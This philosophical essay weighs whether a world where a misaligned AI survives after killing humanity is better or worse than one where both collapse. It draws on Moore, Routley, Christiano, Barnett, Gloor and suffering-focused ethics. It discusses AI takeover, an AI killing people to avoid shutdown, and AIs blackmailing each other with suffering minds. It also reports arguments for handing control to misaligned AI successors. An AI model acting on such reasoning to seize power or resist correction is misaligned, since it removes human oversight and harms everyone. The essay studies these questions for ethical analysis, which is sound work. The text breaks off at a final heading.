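According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, this was one of the book's most contested claims in the years after it appeared. Later in the same book, Moore allowed that beauty on its own has little value at most and may have none. By 1942 he thought that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having some experience. His definition of beauty was already close to that view, since he called a thing beautiful if admiring it is good in itself. An unseen valley can meet that definition, but the good is in admiring it, and after humanity and the AI have both collapsed there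 may be nobody left to do so.

### Routley's last man

Seventy years after Moore, the philosopher Richard Routley asked what a person may do to nature when nobody else is left. He imagined a last man who survives the collapse of the world system and sets about killing every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly if need be. Routley was attacking a principle he found at the core of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man does not violate this principle if "others" means other people. Routley thought the man was still acting wrongly, and so rejected the principle.

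Lamb (2018) argues in *The Last Man* that very little else follows. Routley's 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic (or final) value, and one can reject the principle without believing that trees have it. Routley tentatively suggested a replacement principle that would also forbid acts that would harm people if they were placed in the environment. He did not think much of it, but it shows that the last man could be acting wrongly for reasons that still refer to people.

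The man's motives complicate matters too, since he seems to be killing things for no reason. In Routley's second version there are many last people, whom radiation has made sterile. They humanely kill off the wild animals and the fish and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations, perhaps to meet reasonable needs or to keep themselves occupied. Routley thought these people also behaved badly. Lamb considers this version an advance because it lets someone who believes in intrinsic value weigh the value of living things against a real benefit to people.

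The philosopher Don Mannison objected that both cases depend on how they feel to the reader, and asked what anyone could say to a person who felt otherwise. He held that a world without valuers has no values. Roman Altshuler tries to explain the intuition by looking at human beings and what binds them. Under one approach he examines, environmental virtue ethics, the last man might be wrong because he is being arrogant or destructive, whatever the forest is worth. The example would then not help us value a joint collapse, since nobody would be left to behave well or badly.

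Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, tried a similar case with works of art. He thought that if all of humanity were certain to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would also regret the destruction of some great works at the same moment. Lamb suspects that few people share this intuition. Those who do should find a joint collapse a little worse if the museums burn down than if they stay standing with no visitors.

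### Whether value needs a witness

Mannison's remark confuses where value comes from with which things can have it. Hyde (2018) separates the two questions in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?* Even if all value comes from human valuing, things other than humans could still be valuable for their own sake. A woman who plants an oak wood may want it to stand for centuries after her death, whether or not anyone walks there. She values the wood itself, and it will outlast her. People alive now could likewise value an Earth with no people on it.

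Sidgwick would answer that the wood's survival is worth nothing unless some creature enjoys it or suffers less because of it. Moore's and Routley's examples don't refute him, because he can attribute our intuitions to our imagining a visitor or judging the last man's character. But those explanations don't prove him right, and someone who considers them and still thinks the unseen wood matters is not making an obvious mistake.

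Hyde also denies that intrinsic value must be infinite or the same everywhere. He quotes Routley's later view that value is spread patchily across the universe, so a rainforest might have far more of it than a field of wheat. Someone who agrees can count the surviving forests as one good thing about a joint collapse without pretending they make up for eight billion deaths.

Human-centred ethics, by contrast, values nature for its benefits to people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* lists the usual human-centred reasons for protecting nature: pollution damages health, lost species might have provided medicines, and wilderness inspires awe. These reasons all depend on people existing, so on this view a river that would have supplied a city with clean water has no value once everyone is dead.

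### The animals that remain

The world after a joint collapse would almost certainly still contain beings that can feel, although the discussion so far has treated it as if it would not. Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that an engineered pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals, because pathogens do not easily cross between such species. Most of the beings whose welfare matters have always been nonhuman animals, so the loss of humans alone would barely reduce their total number. A nuclear war would harm animals more than a virus would, but many fish and small sea creatures would probably survive it.

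Farm animals would fare worst. Many would die of thirst or hunger in their sheds within days, and nobody would breed replacements. Some philosophers would consider the end of farming a large gain. Mogensen cites Todd May, who argues that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people torment so many animals. Paul Taylor wrote in 1981 that the rest of the community of life would most likely greet our extinction with a hearty "Good riddance!" He believed that every living thing has moral status.

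Taylor holds that an oak or a patch of moss matters for its own sake, although it feels nothing. Others value whole species or ecosystems, which may have no interests of their own. People who hold either view can agree that a living Earth would be a good thing for humanity to leave behind. But many philosophers hold that something has moral status only if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. For them, a forest matters only because of the animals in it, and the forest could make the world worse if their lives are bad.

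There is a simple argument that wild animals' lives are usually bad on balance when added together. Most species produce far more young than the environment can support, so most animals die early, from hunger, cold, disease or predators. Suppose a pair of songbirds hatches twenty chicks over their lifetime, in a population that is neither growing nor shrinking. On average, two chicks live to breed and eighteen do not. If each full life is worth +10 and each short one −*w*, the twenty lives together are worth 20 − 18*w*. This is negative if *w* is more than about 1.1, which means a short life needs to be only about a ninth as bad as a full life is good. For a fish that lays a million eggs, the break-even point is far lower.

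These numbers are invented, and the argument has weak points. A fish larva that dies on its first day may feel nothing, and a quick death may involve very little pain. Nobody knows how to measure a wren's welfare, let alone add it to a beetle's. The evidence doesn't establish that most wild animals have bad lives, but it also gives little support to the common view that they are mostly content.

Moore would have had particular reason to worry about the suffering of wild animals, because he thought pain was a very great evil and pleasure on its own a minor good at most. On that view, these animals would need to feel much more pleasure than pain for their lives to be good overall. The real Earth has animals, unlike the beautiful world Moore imagined, and by his values their pain could easily outweigh the scenery's beauty.

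If people disappeared, wild animals would move into the fields and suburbs, and their numbers would probably grow. They might survive for hundreds of millions of years, perhaps producing another intelligent species. Until then, nobody would try to reduce hunger or disease among them, though nobody would take them to other planets either. The surviving biosphere's value, whether positive or negative, could be very large by human standards.

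### Whether nature would outlast the AI

The biosphere affects the comparison only if a persisting AI would treat it differently from a failed one. In the LessWrong post *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, plex (2024) argues that it would. People can take comfort in the thought that nature will reclaim the cities after a nuclear war or runaway warming, but a misaligned superintelligence would still be there after killing everyone. It would compete with plants and animals for sunlight and atoms, as humans already do, but far more effectively.

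The post argues that a planet is a wasteful way to arrange matter. Under each square metre of usable surface lie millions of tonnes of rock and magma (about twelve million, if the Earth's mass is divided by its surface area). An AI with almost any large goal could do more with that material by turning it into machinery in space that captures the sun's output, so it might eventually take the whole planet apart. The post treats exceptions, such as an AI that happens to value nature for its own sake, as possible but unlikely.

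One reader objected that even human extinction is unlikely after a takeover, for much the same reasons Greenblatt gives. In response, plex said the post concerns only what happens to nature if the AI has killed everyone, and edited a paragraph that had claimed more. This restriction matters because an AI that exterminates humanity has already shown that it is not very kind.

Another commenter described how an AI might kill all the people and still spare nature. Many people value conservation, and it may be a fairly simple goal for a somewhat misaligned AI to pick up. Such an AI might be unable to take power reliably without killing everyone, but whales and oak trees would not threaten its position, and it would give up very little by leaving one planet alone. When pressed for a number, this commenter put the chance that nature survives at around 1% if humans literally go extinct, and in the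 tens of percent if the AI kills most people but keeps a few. For the extinction case, plex's estimate was below 0.1%.

Others doubted that an AI could use up the whole planet. Most of the Earth is iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, and one reader expected an AI to run short of other elements it needed long before then. The same reader pointed to the time when microbes first filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to most existing life. Far more complicated life followed, though an observer at the time might have predicted nothing but green slime, and some of the organisms that couldn't tolerate oxygen still survive in isolated places. This is a fair warning against simple forecasts, but the microbes, unlike such an AI, had no plan to use the whole planet. Waste heat from an AI's industry might also be enough to ruin the Earth for animals, even if the AI never dismantled it.

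If the AI felt nothing and stripped the Earth bare, the two outcomes would compare as follows under the main views, leaving aside how the people and animals died.

| What counts | Living Earth after a joint collapse | Earth stripped by an AI that feels nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nature's usefulness to people | Zero | Zero |
| Welfare, if wild lives are mostly good | Positive | Zero |
| Welfare, if wild lives are mostly bad | Negative | Zero |
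| Suffering only | Negative | Zero |
| Living things, species or ecosystems | Positive | Zero |
| Beauty, seen or unseen | Positive | Zero, or negative if ugliness is bad in itself |

The argument over plex's odds matters far less to this comparison than whether the living Earth has positive or negative value. Let *B* be that value and *p* the chance that the living Earth survives under the AI. If a joint collapse leaves nature intact, the expected difference between the outcomes is (1 − *p*)*B*. This is 0.999*B* if *p* is 0.1% and 0.99*B* if it is 1%. Even at 30%, which might suit an AI that kept a few people alive, it is still 0.7*B*. A conservationist, for whom *B* is positive, would count nearly all of that difference in favour of joint collapse, while someone who thinks wild animals mostly suffer would count it in favour of the AI.

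## The case that a surviving AI would have value

An AI that felt nothing and stripped the Earth bare would leave a world worth zero on most views. But the AI might have feelings, or it might fill other planets with beings who do. If those lives went well, AI succession would have value that joint collapse lacks. On the total view, that value could matter far more than anything that happens to Earth's forests.

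### Mattering and doing good

In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes being a moral patient from having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. A dictator who enjoys his palace is a moral patient, so his pain would matter, but his country is worse off when he gets what he wants. It could also be good to satisfy the preferences of a machine that has no inner life and is not a moral patient, for example if it wanted to spend centuries building pleasant towns for creatures who can enjoy them.

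| | Its aims lead to good things | Its aims lead to nothing of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI is a moral patient | A happy AI that creates other happy beings | A happy AI that makes paperclips |
| The AI feels nothing | An unfeeling machine that looks after people or animals | An unfeeling machine that makes paperclips |

On the total view, only the unfeeling paperclip maker is worth no more than a lifeless world, though an AI whose aims caused a lot of suffering could be worth less.

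Christiano thinks that in the long run the AI's aims matter far more than whether it is a moral patient. An AI might want to make objects of a certain kind that turn out to be conscious, but he doubts that this would produce much value, because nobody would be designing them to have good lives. Poultry farms, for example, contain billions of birds that can probably feel, but the farms exist to produce meat and eggs, and the birds' lives are mostly poor.

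Christiano also worries that kind people will move from "we should care how AIs are treated" to "we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do". Companies will be able to train AIs to win people's sympathy. He imagines an AI with aims like PepsiCo's that is better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. He accepts that people might make the opposite mistake and be cruel to machines that deserve sympathy.

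Optimists often compare AIs to children, who turn out differently from their parents and may still make them proud. Christiano thinks comparing them to corporations is just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the galaxy in pursuit of profit, or of something that had once resembled profit, might have value, but it is not obvious that it would.

### Christiano's good successor

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want. If the aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a future controlled by a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

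A surviving AI has to meet a much lower standard to be better than joint collapse. An AI whose future was worth 0.05 would be a dreadful successor, but still better than a universe that nobody ever used. In the discussion under his essay, Christiano agreed that a universe of paperclips would be better than extinction. He had also pointed out that if paperclips were halfway between extinction and a flourishing future, avoiding them would be nearly as important as avoiding extinction.

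When he forced himself to guess, he estimated that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building misaligned AI. He thought further reflection could move this figure down to zero or above 90%.

His argument that some misaligned AIs would be good successors starts from the golden rule. He would be uncomfortable if the people of Earth ruined the people of Alpha Centauri to benefit themselves, much as he would if one country did this to another. An AI could be in a similar position to those aliens. If it came from the same range of possible civilizations as humanity did, people would have little claim to the universe except that they got there first.

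He then describes how someone might make an AI like that, in a proposal he calls implausible and, later, completely insane. Engineers simulate an Earth and let evolution run, restarting it as often as necessary, until a civilization appears. When it is slightly less advanced than ours, they show its inhabitants the real world and give them control. Because the inhabitants run on computers, they might think a thousand times faster than we do and would soon overtake us. An ecological disaster would threaten them less. They would also find it easier to build AI safely, since it would not think much faster than they did.

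If every civilization followed this plan, each would give up its home and get a new one inside an alien simulation. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilizations would keep their own planets and accept new ones as well. He therefore suggests testing the simulated people first, and handing over control only if they would do the same for a civilization they had simulated. If one civilization in ten passes, the engineers need about ten attempts, so the plan takes ten times the resources but is otherwise much the same.

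He also offers a self-interested reason to take part. We might be in such a test ourselves, run by somebody outside our universe to see whether we would be generous. If so, we would lose our own way out by deciding selfishly.

One commenter saw a gap in the test. A civilization that would give power to just anyone is a poor choice, because it might pass the universe on to a selfish one. The engineers would have to predict whether the simulated people would check their own candidates, and whether those candidates would check theirs, without running every simulation inside every other. Christiano thought they could learn enough by putting simulated individuals and groups through many different situations. The commenter thought the prediction might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

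These arguments do little to support the case for an AI that has killed everyone. Christiano's test is meant to identify beings who would give up power rather than gamble with extinction, and this AI drove humanity extinct in taking power. It might still do good things, for instance if it killed people only because they were about to shut it down, but the golden rule gives no particular reason to expect this. The argument for good successors is mainly about AIs that people choose to trust, and people would never have trusted most of the AIs in AI succession.

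Even if engineers knew how to build a misaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned one. People with an aligned AI could take their time, work out what makes a life worth living, and perhaps decide to fill the universe with machines. Nobody could undo a mistaken handover. He regards a good successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too difficult.

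### Barnett's doubts about human control

This preference depends on people using their time and power well. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and the economy, is not convinced that they would. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he argues that on the total view, a future run by misaligned AIs is not clearly worse than one run by humans. Because that view counts everyone's welfare equally, aligned AI would be better only if it made happy beings more likely to exist. He thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are weak.

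Barnett sees little basis for thinking that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than misaligned ones, because engineers will probably build both by similar methods. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way.

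An odd goal also doesn't rule out a good life. Some people get real satisfaction from owning a luxury watch, and Barnett sees no reason why a conscious machine couldn't get as much from a paperclip.

The other reason is that humans might be keener to create happy beings. Barnett replies that very few people are total utilitarians. People are having fewer children, they breed animals mainly to eat them, and they like to leave wilderness alone even where it could hold data centres full of happy minds. He expects that people with aligned AI would mostly spend their wealth on themselves and their families. A misaligned AI trained on human writing would have learned the same moral ideas and might give more weight to the utilitarian ones than people do.

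In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he would be happy to give legal standing and some control over the future to misaligned AIs, as he would to human children who did not share his exact values.

He still thinks alignment is valuable, because it is clearly good for people alive now and for anyone who wants the human species to survive for its own sake. He thinks human extinction would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time.

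Barnett also notes that an AI catastrophe differs from an asteroid strike because the AIs would probably build a civilization after people were gone. In a joint collapse this difference disappears, since the universe ends up as empty as it would after the asteroid. His argument counts more heavily against joint collapse than against alignment, because the AIs' lives only need to be good on the whole for misaligned AI to be better than an empty universe on the total view, while the AIs would have to match whatever people would have achieved for it to be no worse than human rule.

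Much of the debate in the essay's comments was about where most of the value in a future would come from. One commenter, who works on preventing AI takeover, thought it would come from people deliberately using computers to create the best lives they could. A computer devoted to this could hold far more welfare than one whose occupants were doing something else. If so, the value of a future depends mainly on how much those in control would devote to creating good lives, and the ordinary happiness of consumers and workers hardly matters. The commenter expected thoughtful humans to do better on this measure than AIs that had seized power.

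Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself blissful for selfish reasons adds as much welfare as one that makes another AI blissful out of kindness. The commenter replied that selfish beings have little reason to create many others, so far fewer beings would exist. The commenter added that current training methods seem likely to produce AIs that want certain things to happen in the world rather than pleasant experiences for themselves.

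In another commenter's toy model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours, with equal weight. Your values then get 1/1,000 of the future. An AI that picked a thousand sets at random would have a 1/1,000 chance of including yours, and would give them 1/1,000 of the weight if it did, so their expected share would be one in a million.

The result depends heavily on the random choice, which Barnett disputes. If training on human writing raised the chance of including your values to one half, their expected share would be 1/2,000, half of what they get under humans. Barnett also objected that the next generation of humans will have different values too, and that utilitarianism hardly existed a thousand years ago. The commenter agreed this was a worry, but expected to have more in common with future humans than with an AI.

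Any of these shares is better than zero, the share in a joint collapse. But this favours AI succession only if the AI's other values don't lead to anything terrible. A future that gives a millionth of its resources to happy lives and a thousandth to miserable ones would probably be worse than no future.

Several readers would have preferred to keep the choice open, since people who controlled a safe AI could still hand over the universe later. Barnett said that this gives human judgment a special status that he finds arbitrary. Whether or not he is right, people no longer have that choice after a catastrophe. Under AI succession, the AI still has options and only it can choose among them, while joint collapse leaves no options for people or the AI.

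### A ranking of three futures

In *Eric Neyman's Shortform* (2024), Neyman complained that people working on AI alignment, including himself, had not thought enough about whether an aligned AI would make a better world by their own values. He asked them whether a misaligned AI's world "rounds to zero" or has substantial positive value.

One reader replied that a misaligned AI in control would probably be somewhat worse than no spacefaring civilization from Earth, because aliens might otherwise use the resources, but considerably better than nobody ever making heavy use of them. If Earth never recovered from a joint collapse, it would produce no spacefaring civilization, so this reader would slightly prefer that outcome to AI succession. If there were no chance that anyone else would use the resources, the reader would strongly prefer AI succession.

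The reader also gave some rough fractions, with very little confidence in them. If a future decided entirely by the reader's own considered values is worth 1, human control would be worth about two thirds, because the reader expects people who reflect carefully to reach fairly similar conclusions. AI control seems to be worth about a ninth. The wording could also mean that a ninth is lost, but that would rank AI control above human control, and the reader likes AI values less than human ones. On these figures, AI control is worth about one sixth as much as human control.

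The AI's seizure of power counts against it in this estimate, because it shows that people tried and failed to give the AI values that would have stopped it. Its other values may have gone wrong too. The reader also expected AIs to be treated worse under a misaligned AI than under humans, but thought the welfare of working AIs would be a tiny part of the total either way.

The estimate of one ninth leaves out trade with distant civilizations. The reader guessed that trade would supply perhaps half of the value of AI control, so including it would roughly double the estimate to two ninths. That figure can't be compared with the two thirds for humans, because humans could trade too.

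### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is a kind of cooperation between parties who can never exchange anything, even messages. They might live in parts of the universe too far apart for light ever to travel between them.

Suppose an AI that rules a thousand galaxies wants to build towers, and a civilization somewhere else also has a thousand galaxies and wants happy people. Both care about what happens everywhere, and both would especially like at least a little of what they value in every region. Each would then consider it a good trade for the AI to give one galaxy to happy people and the civilization to give one to towers. Each would lose 0.1% of its own region and get some of what it values in a region that had none.

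The AI and a civilization elsewhere can't sign a contract, and neither would ever know if the other cheated. But each can work out what kinds of civilization are likely to exist and how they would think about this problem. The AI might reason that if it kept all its galaxies because nobody could check, a civilization that thinks the same way would do so too, and both would miss out. If it gives up some of them for the other's benefit, it should expect similar civilizations to do the same. It therefore has a reason to cooperate, even though cooperating doesn't cause anything to happen elsewhere.

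Not everyone accepts this reasoning. If an agent should consider only what its actions will cause, the AI should keep its galaxies for itself. The bargain also depends on the existence of distant civilizations that want something the AI can make and can predict what it will do. But for someone who accepts the reasoning, even an AI whose own aims are worthless could end up creating happy people, because a distant civilization would do something the AI values in return.

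Joint collapse would end this trade from our part of the universe, because an AI that has stopped running has nothing to offer. An AI that causes a joint collapse might also have been unlikely to trade even if it had kept running. For example, if its aims covered only the next week, it would have had little interest in towers beyond the edge of the visible universe.

### Whether the value is positive at all

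A second reader asked why anyone should expect these values to be positive. Their best guess was that a misaligned AI in control of the universe would have negative expected value, partly because they gave some weight to ethical views that focus on suffering.

The first reader answered that extreme good and extreme bad seemed fairly balanced, although the worst use of a computer might be about five times as bad as the best use is good. The AI's own aims would most likely produce almost nothing of value, good or bad, with some chance of something good. Any harm it did by accident would be much smaller, per unit of computing, than the good someone could do deliberately. Distant civilizations might threaten one another as well as trade, but carrying out a threat wastes resources, so the first reader expected trade to create more value than threats destroyed.

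The second reader was less hopeful about threats and added that a misaligned AI could compete with better civilizations for influence over AIs elsewhere, some of which may be vulnerable to manipulation from afar. Our universe may also be such a small part of everything that exists that a civilization's main effect is its influence on the rest. If an aligned AI would make the rest better and a misaligned one would make it worse, that difference could outweigh the value of any happy people the misaligned AI created here as part of a trade.

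The first reader thought this concern was reasonable, but doubted that civilizations would extort more than 5% of the resources that matter. Gains from trade might be worth about 10% of the value of our universe, so they would matter more than the contest over extortion. The first reader also doubted that the size of our universe made much difference. The ruler of a small universe has less to bargain with, so its influence elsewhere shrinks along with the value it can create at home.

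Neither reader had evidence for these percentages, and the first admitted being wildly uncertain about them. Both readers agree that the answer depends on the sign and size of two values, that of what the AI itself wants and that of how it deals with others. If both are close to zero, AI succession has about the same value as an empty universe.

### People who welcome AI successors

Some people would go beyond Barnett and welcome machines taking over from humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in the 1980s and 1990s of "mind children", machines built in our image that would carry civilization further than people could. He thought we should give them every advantage and step aside once we had nothing left to contribute. He also expected the machines to support people in a comfortable retirement.

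Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it for what it does well), argued in a 2023 talk that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of fearing it. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it was important that change be voluntary and not imposed on people.

Daniel Faggella, a writer and podcaster on AI, sets stricter requirements for the AI. He uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future instead of us. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He does not think that whichever AI wins a commercial race is likely to qualify.

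A misaligned AI that kills everyone is far from what Moravec and Sutton hoped for, since it gives people no retirement and no choice. The AI could still meet Faggella's conditions, because they concern what the successor is like more than how it came to power. So someone who shares his view could condemn the takeover but, once it had happened, be relieved that the AI kept running.

Jan Kulveit, who researches AI risk at Charles University in Prague, has tried to explain why such ideas spread. People who build or admire AI may be uncomfortable with the idea that it could destroy humanity. Believing that being replaced would be progress removes that discomfort, so the belief would appeal to them whether or not it was true. This doesn't show that the belief is false, since people can have bad reasons for believing something correct, but it is a good reason to ask for a stronger argument than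 an inspiring comparison with children. Christiano similarly feared that people would use the subject as an excuse to hope for the best.

### The fragility of value

The most serious objection to all of these hopes is Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that value is fragile. Human values have many parts, and a future that left out just one could be worth almost nothing, even if it kept all the others. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with every human value except a liking for novelty might find the single best experience available and repeat it forever.

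If he is right, giving an AI values that lead anywhere good would take great precision, and a misaligned AI by definition has not received the values its makers intended. One of Neyman's readers had tried to find a standard for good successors that did not favour humans, but concluded that all such standards were very brittle and that preferring humans seemed to work better in most cases. Another reader expected a misaligned AI to become fixated on some strange target and fill the universe with it, leaving few minds of any kind.

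Barnett replies that an AI doesn't get its values at random, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, in which boredom, friendship and fairness come up constantly. He accepts that an AI could understand all of these without caring about any of them, so this training makes good values more likely but does not guarantee them. The reader who ranked the three futures also thought values could vary quite a lot before the results became much worse.

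The boredom example is less persuasive on the total view than it first appears. If a mind really has the same blissful experience every second for ten billion years, the total welfare is enormous. To call that future worthless, we have to believe that variety matters as well as how good each moment feels. Many people believe this, but then they are not relying only on the total view. They might also think the repeated bliss was a sad waste of a universe and still prefer it to nothing.

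Even if the argument is entirely right, the AI's future would be worth roughly nothing, which is no worse than an empty universe. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore regard the AI's failure as no great loss, but needs a further reason to be glad of it, such as the risk of suffering or the chance that someone else would use the resources well.

### The AI's own end

If the AI is a moral patient, its failure in a joint collapse may also be a death. Suppose ten million copies are running when the generators use up their diesel, and each copy loses as much as a person does by dying. This would add the equivalent of ten million deaths to the eight billion human ones, an increase of about 0.125%. Eight billion copies would double the toll.

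The copies are hard to count, though. If they have separate memories and are doing different things, it seems natural to count each one. But ten million machines thinking exactly the same thought might be ten million minds or only one. Anyone adding up welfare has to decide which, and the answer makes a very large difference to the total.

It's also unclear whether losing power would kill an AI. Its weights and memories would remain on the drives, so for a while its state would be more like a coma, though nobody would be left to wake it. If a later civilization restarted the AI while a copy was still readable, the AI would have lost only the years in between. Otherwise its end would become permanent when the last readable copy decayed.

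How bad the power failure would be for the AI depends on what makes death bad. If death is bad because it takes away good experiences, an AI that was enjoying its existence would lose something even if it never cared about continuing. But an AI built to be indifferent to its own end might lose nothing if death is bad because it frustrates a desire to live. And if the AI's existence was miserable, the power failure would spare it further suffering.

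A murderer's welfare usually still counts for something, so an AI's welfare could count even if it had killed eight billion people, though some people will feel that it deserves no sympathy. Some copies may also have taken no part in the killing. For example, an AI that had been predicting the weather in the same data centre would stop running too.

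## The case that a surviving AI would be worse than nothing

A miserable AI would be better off stopped, and so might many of the minds it created. An AI that spread beyond Earth could create far more minds than there have ever been people. If enough of them suffered, AI succession would be worse than joint collapse, even if both began with the same eight billion deaths.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, rate severe suffering on an astronomical scale as comparable to extinction in severity and probability. An AI could cause such suffering without having that as a goal.

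### Workers and simulations

Even an AI with no interest in minds might need them to carry out its projects. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, imagines fleets of robot workers and scientists that develop new technology and organise the expansion into space. Some of them may be able to suffer. Evolution has produced many creatures that can, which he takes as weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also make it able to suffer. An AI that didn't care about suffering would accept it in exchange for even a tiny gain in efficiency.

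Gloor leaves open whether such workers would do their jobs better if they sometimes suffered. Animals may be a poor guide, because evolution might have made their pain more intense than their pleasure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, suggest two reasons. An animal runs from pain but keeps eating for as long as the food tastes good, so it has less time to learn from pain, which therefore has to be stronger. One bad injury can also end an animal's chances of breeding, a far larger effect than any single meal has. An engineered mind need not have this history, so nobody knows whether its ordinary state would be pleasant, unpleasant or neither.

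An AI might also simulate living creatures for research. Gloor suggests, for example, that it might want to understand human psychology, or to estimate how common aliens are and what they are likely to want. It could simulate evolution from the beginning many times on planet-sized computers. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain creatures with feelings, each run might repeat the hunger and disease of a whole planet's wildlife. The AI would have no reason to help the creatures, and helping could spoil the results.

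The AIs with the smallest ambitions might run the most simulations. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would run only the simulations it needed, because each one uses metal that could have become paperclips. Gloor contrasts it with an AI that wants to protect a single paperclip, which has almost no other use for a galaxy and could go on simulating ever less likely threats to its paperclip. An AI that only wants to keep its reward signal at the maximum would behave in much the same way, so Gloor thought safety work on systems trained by reinforcement learning looked especially promising. He adds that the paperclip protector may be easier to bargain with, since it could let others use most of its resources.

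### Conflict and threats

If several civilizations have built AIs that spread through space, some of these AIs may eventually meet and either agree on a border or fight over it. The fighting could cause suffering if the combatants were able to feel, but threats may be a greater danger. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that an agent could create minds in extreme misery to blackmail others who care about them. This might work on a civilization that cared about people's happiness, though not on an AI that only wanted to make paperclips. The blackmailer would prefer the victim to give in, but even without being cruel, it might carry out some threats to make later ones credible.

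Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect agents to spend few resources on conflict, because it is bad for everyone involved. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a critique of their essay, is less confident that powerful AIs would cooperate. Game theory offers several explanations of how rational agents can miss out on very large gains from trade. For example, each side might commit to a hard line before learning that the other has done the same.

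Researchers have begun to look for early signs of such behaviour. The *Measurement Research Agenda* of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that works to prevent astronomical suffering, lists tendencies to make large threats, escalate conflicts and recommend heavy punishments. It also mentions a safeguard called a surrogate goal. An AI with this safeguard would care about something harmless in addition to its real aims, so that a blackmailer would threaten the harmless thing instead.

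### Near misses

Some AIs could be dangerous because their makers almost succeeded in giving them the right aims. Brian Tomasik, a researcher, calls these cases near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering. The small errors in such an AI's aims could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale.

In one of Gloor's versions, the AI's goal refers to humanlike beings and to conditions meant to be good for them. A programming mistake or a loophole makes the conditions bad instead, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with these beings. For example, an AI might try to maximise the number of living people but recognise life only by brain activity. It could then keep trillions of people awake in tanks.

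An AI that aims only to make paperclips has no reason to keep people alive in tanks, but one with more human aims might. Getting an AI's aims closer to human values can therefore make the outcome worse before it makes it better. The implications of Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile also depend on which value is missing. If the AI lacks boredom, the future may be a waste, but if it lacks concern for whether anyone is in pain, the future could be much worse.

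A near-miss AI might be less likely than a paperclip maker to kill everyone, because its goal involves people or beings like them. The danger therefore seems greatest in AI succession where humans survive, although an AI could also kill everyone and later create a population that better fits its goal.

### How much suffering counts

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Mild versions might count a pain twice as heavily as an equally intense pleasure. Stronger versions hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering.

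DiGiovanni defends the stronger versions with a problem that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has a billion people with wonderful lives worth 100 each, or 100 billion in total. Another has ten billion people in constant agony, at −100 each, and two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each. The second world's total is −1,000 billion plus 2,000 billion, or 1,000 billion, so the total view ranks it ten times as good as the first. Counting suffering double would reduce its total to zero, but another trillion barely good lives would put it ahead again. DiGiovanni concludes that anyone who can't accept this should consider a view on which there is some suffering that no amount of good can compensate for.

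Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who also criticised Brauner and Grosse-Holz, offer a thought experiment that supports the same conclusion. They imagine a perfectly rational being that cares only about how its own life feels. They suspect it would refuse a week of the worst possible torture, however great and long-lasting the happiness it could have afterwards. A sceptic can answer that nobody can imagine a billion years of bliss, so our sense that it wouldn't be worth the week of torture is weak evidence. DiGiovanni replies that we also have biases in the other direction, since a species that thought life wasn't worth the suffering would probably have left few descendants.

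The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He compares a person's existence with the case where that person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. For instance, people are not sad about the happiness missing from Mars, but they might be glad that nobody is being tortured there. On his view, never existing is better with respect to pain and no worse with respect to pleasure, so it would be better never to create a machine whose blissful life included even one painful afternoon.

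If Benatar is right, AI succession is worse than joint collapse whenever the AI creates minds that feel any pain, leaving aside its effects on beings who already exist. The usual objection is that he treats the absence of pain and the absence of pleasure differently without enough reason. If both absences are neutral, a mostly happy life can be worth starting, and the comparison again depends on how much pain and pleasure the new minds feel.

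Someone can reject all of these views and still think that the worst use of a computer is worse than the best use is good, as one of Neyman's readers guessed. DiGiovanni points out that even if a good future needs many ingredients, as Yudkowsky argued, agony seems to need only one. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks that a world of mindless pleasure is not very good, but that a world of only intense physical pain is vastly worse than nothing. On this view, an AI that didn't care about minds could easily create something terrible by accident but would hardly ever create something wonderful that way.

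### A small chance of a very bad future

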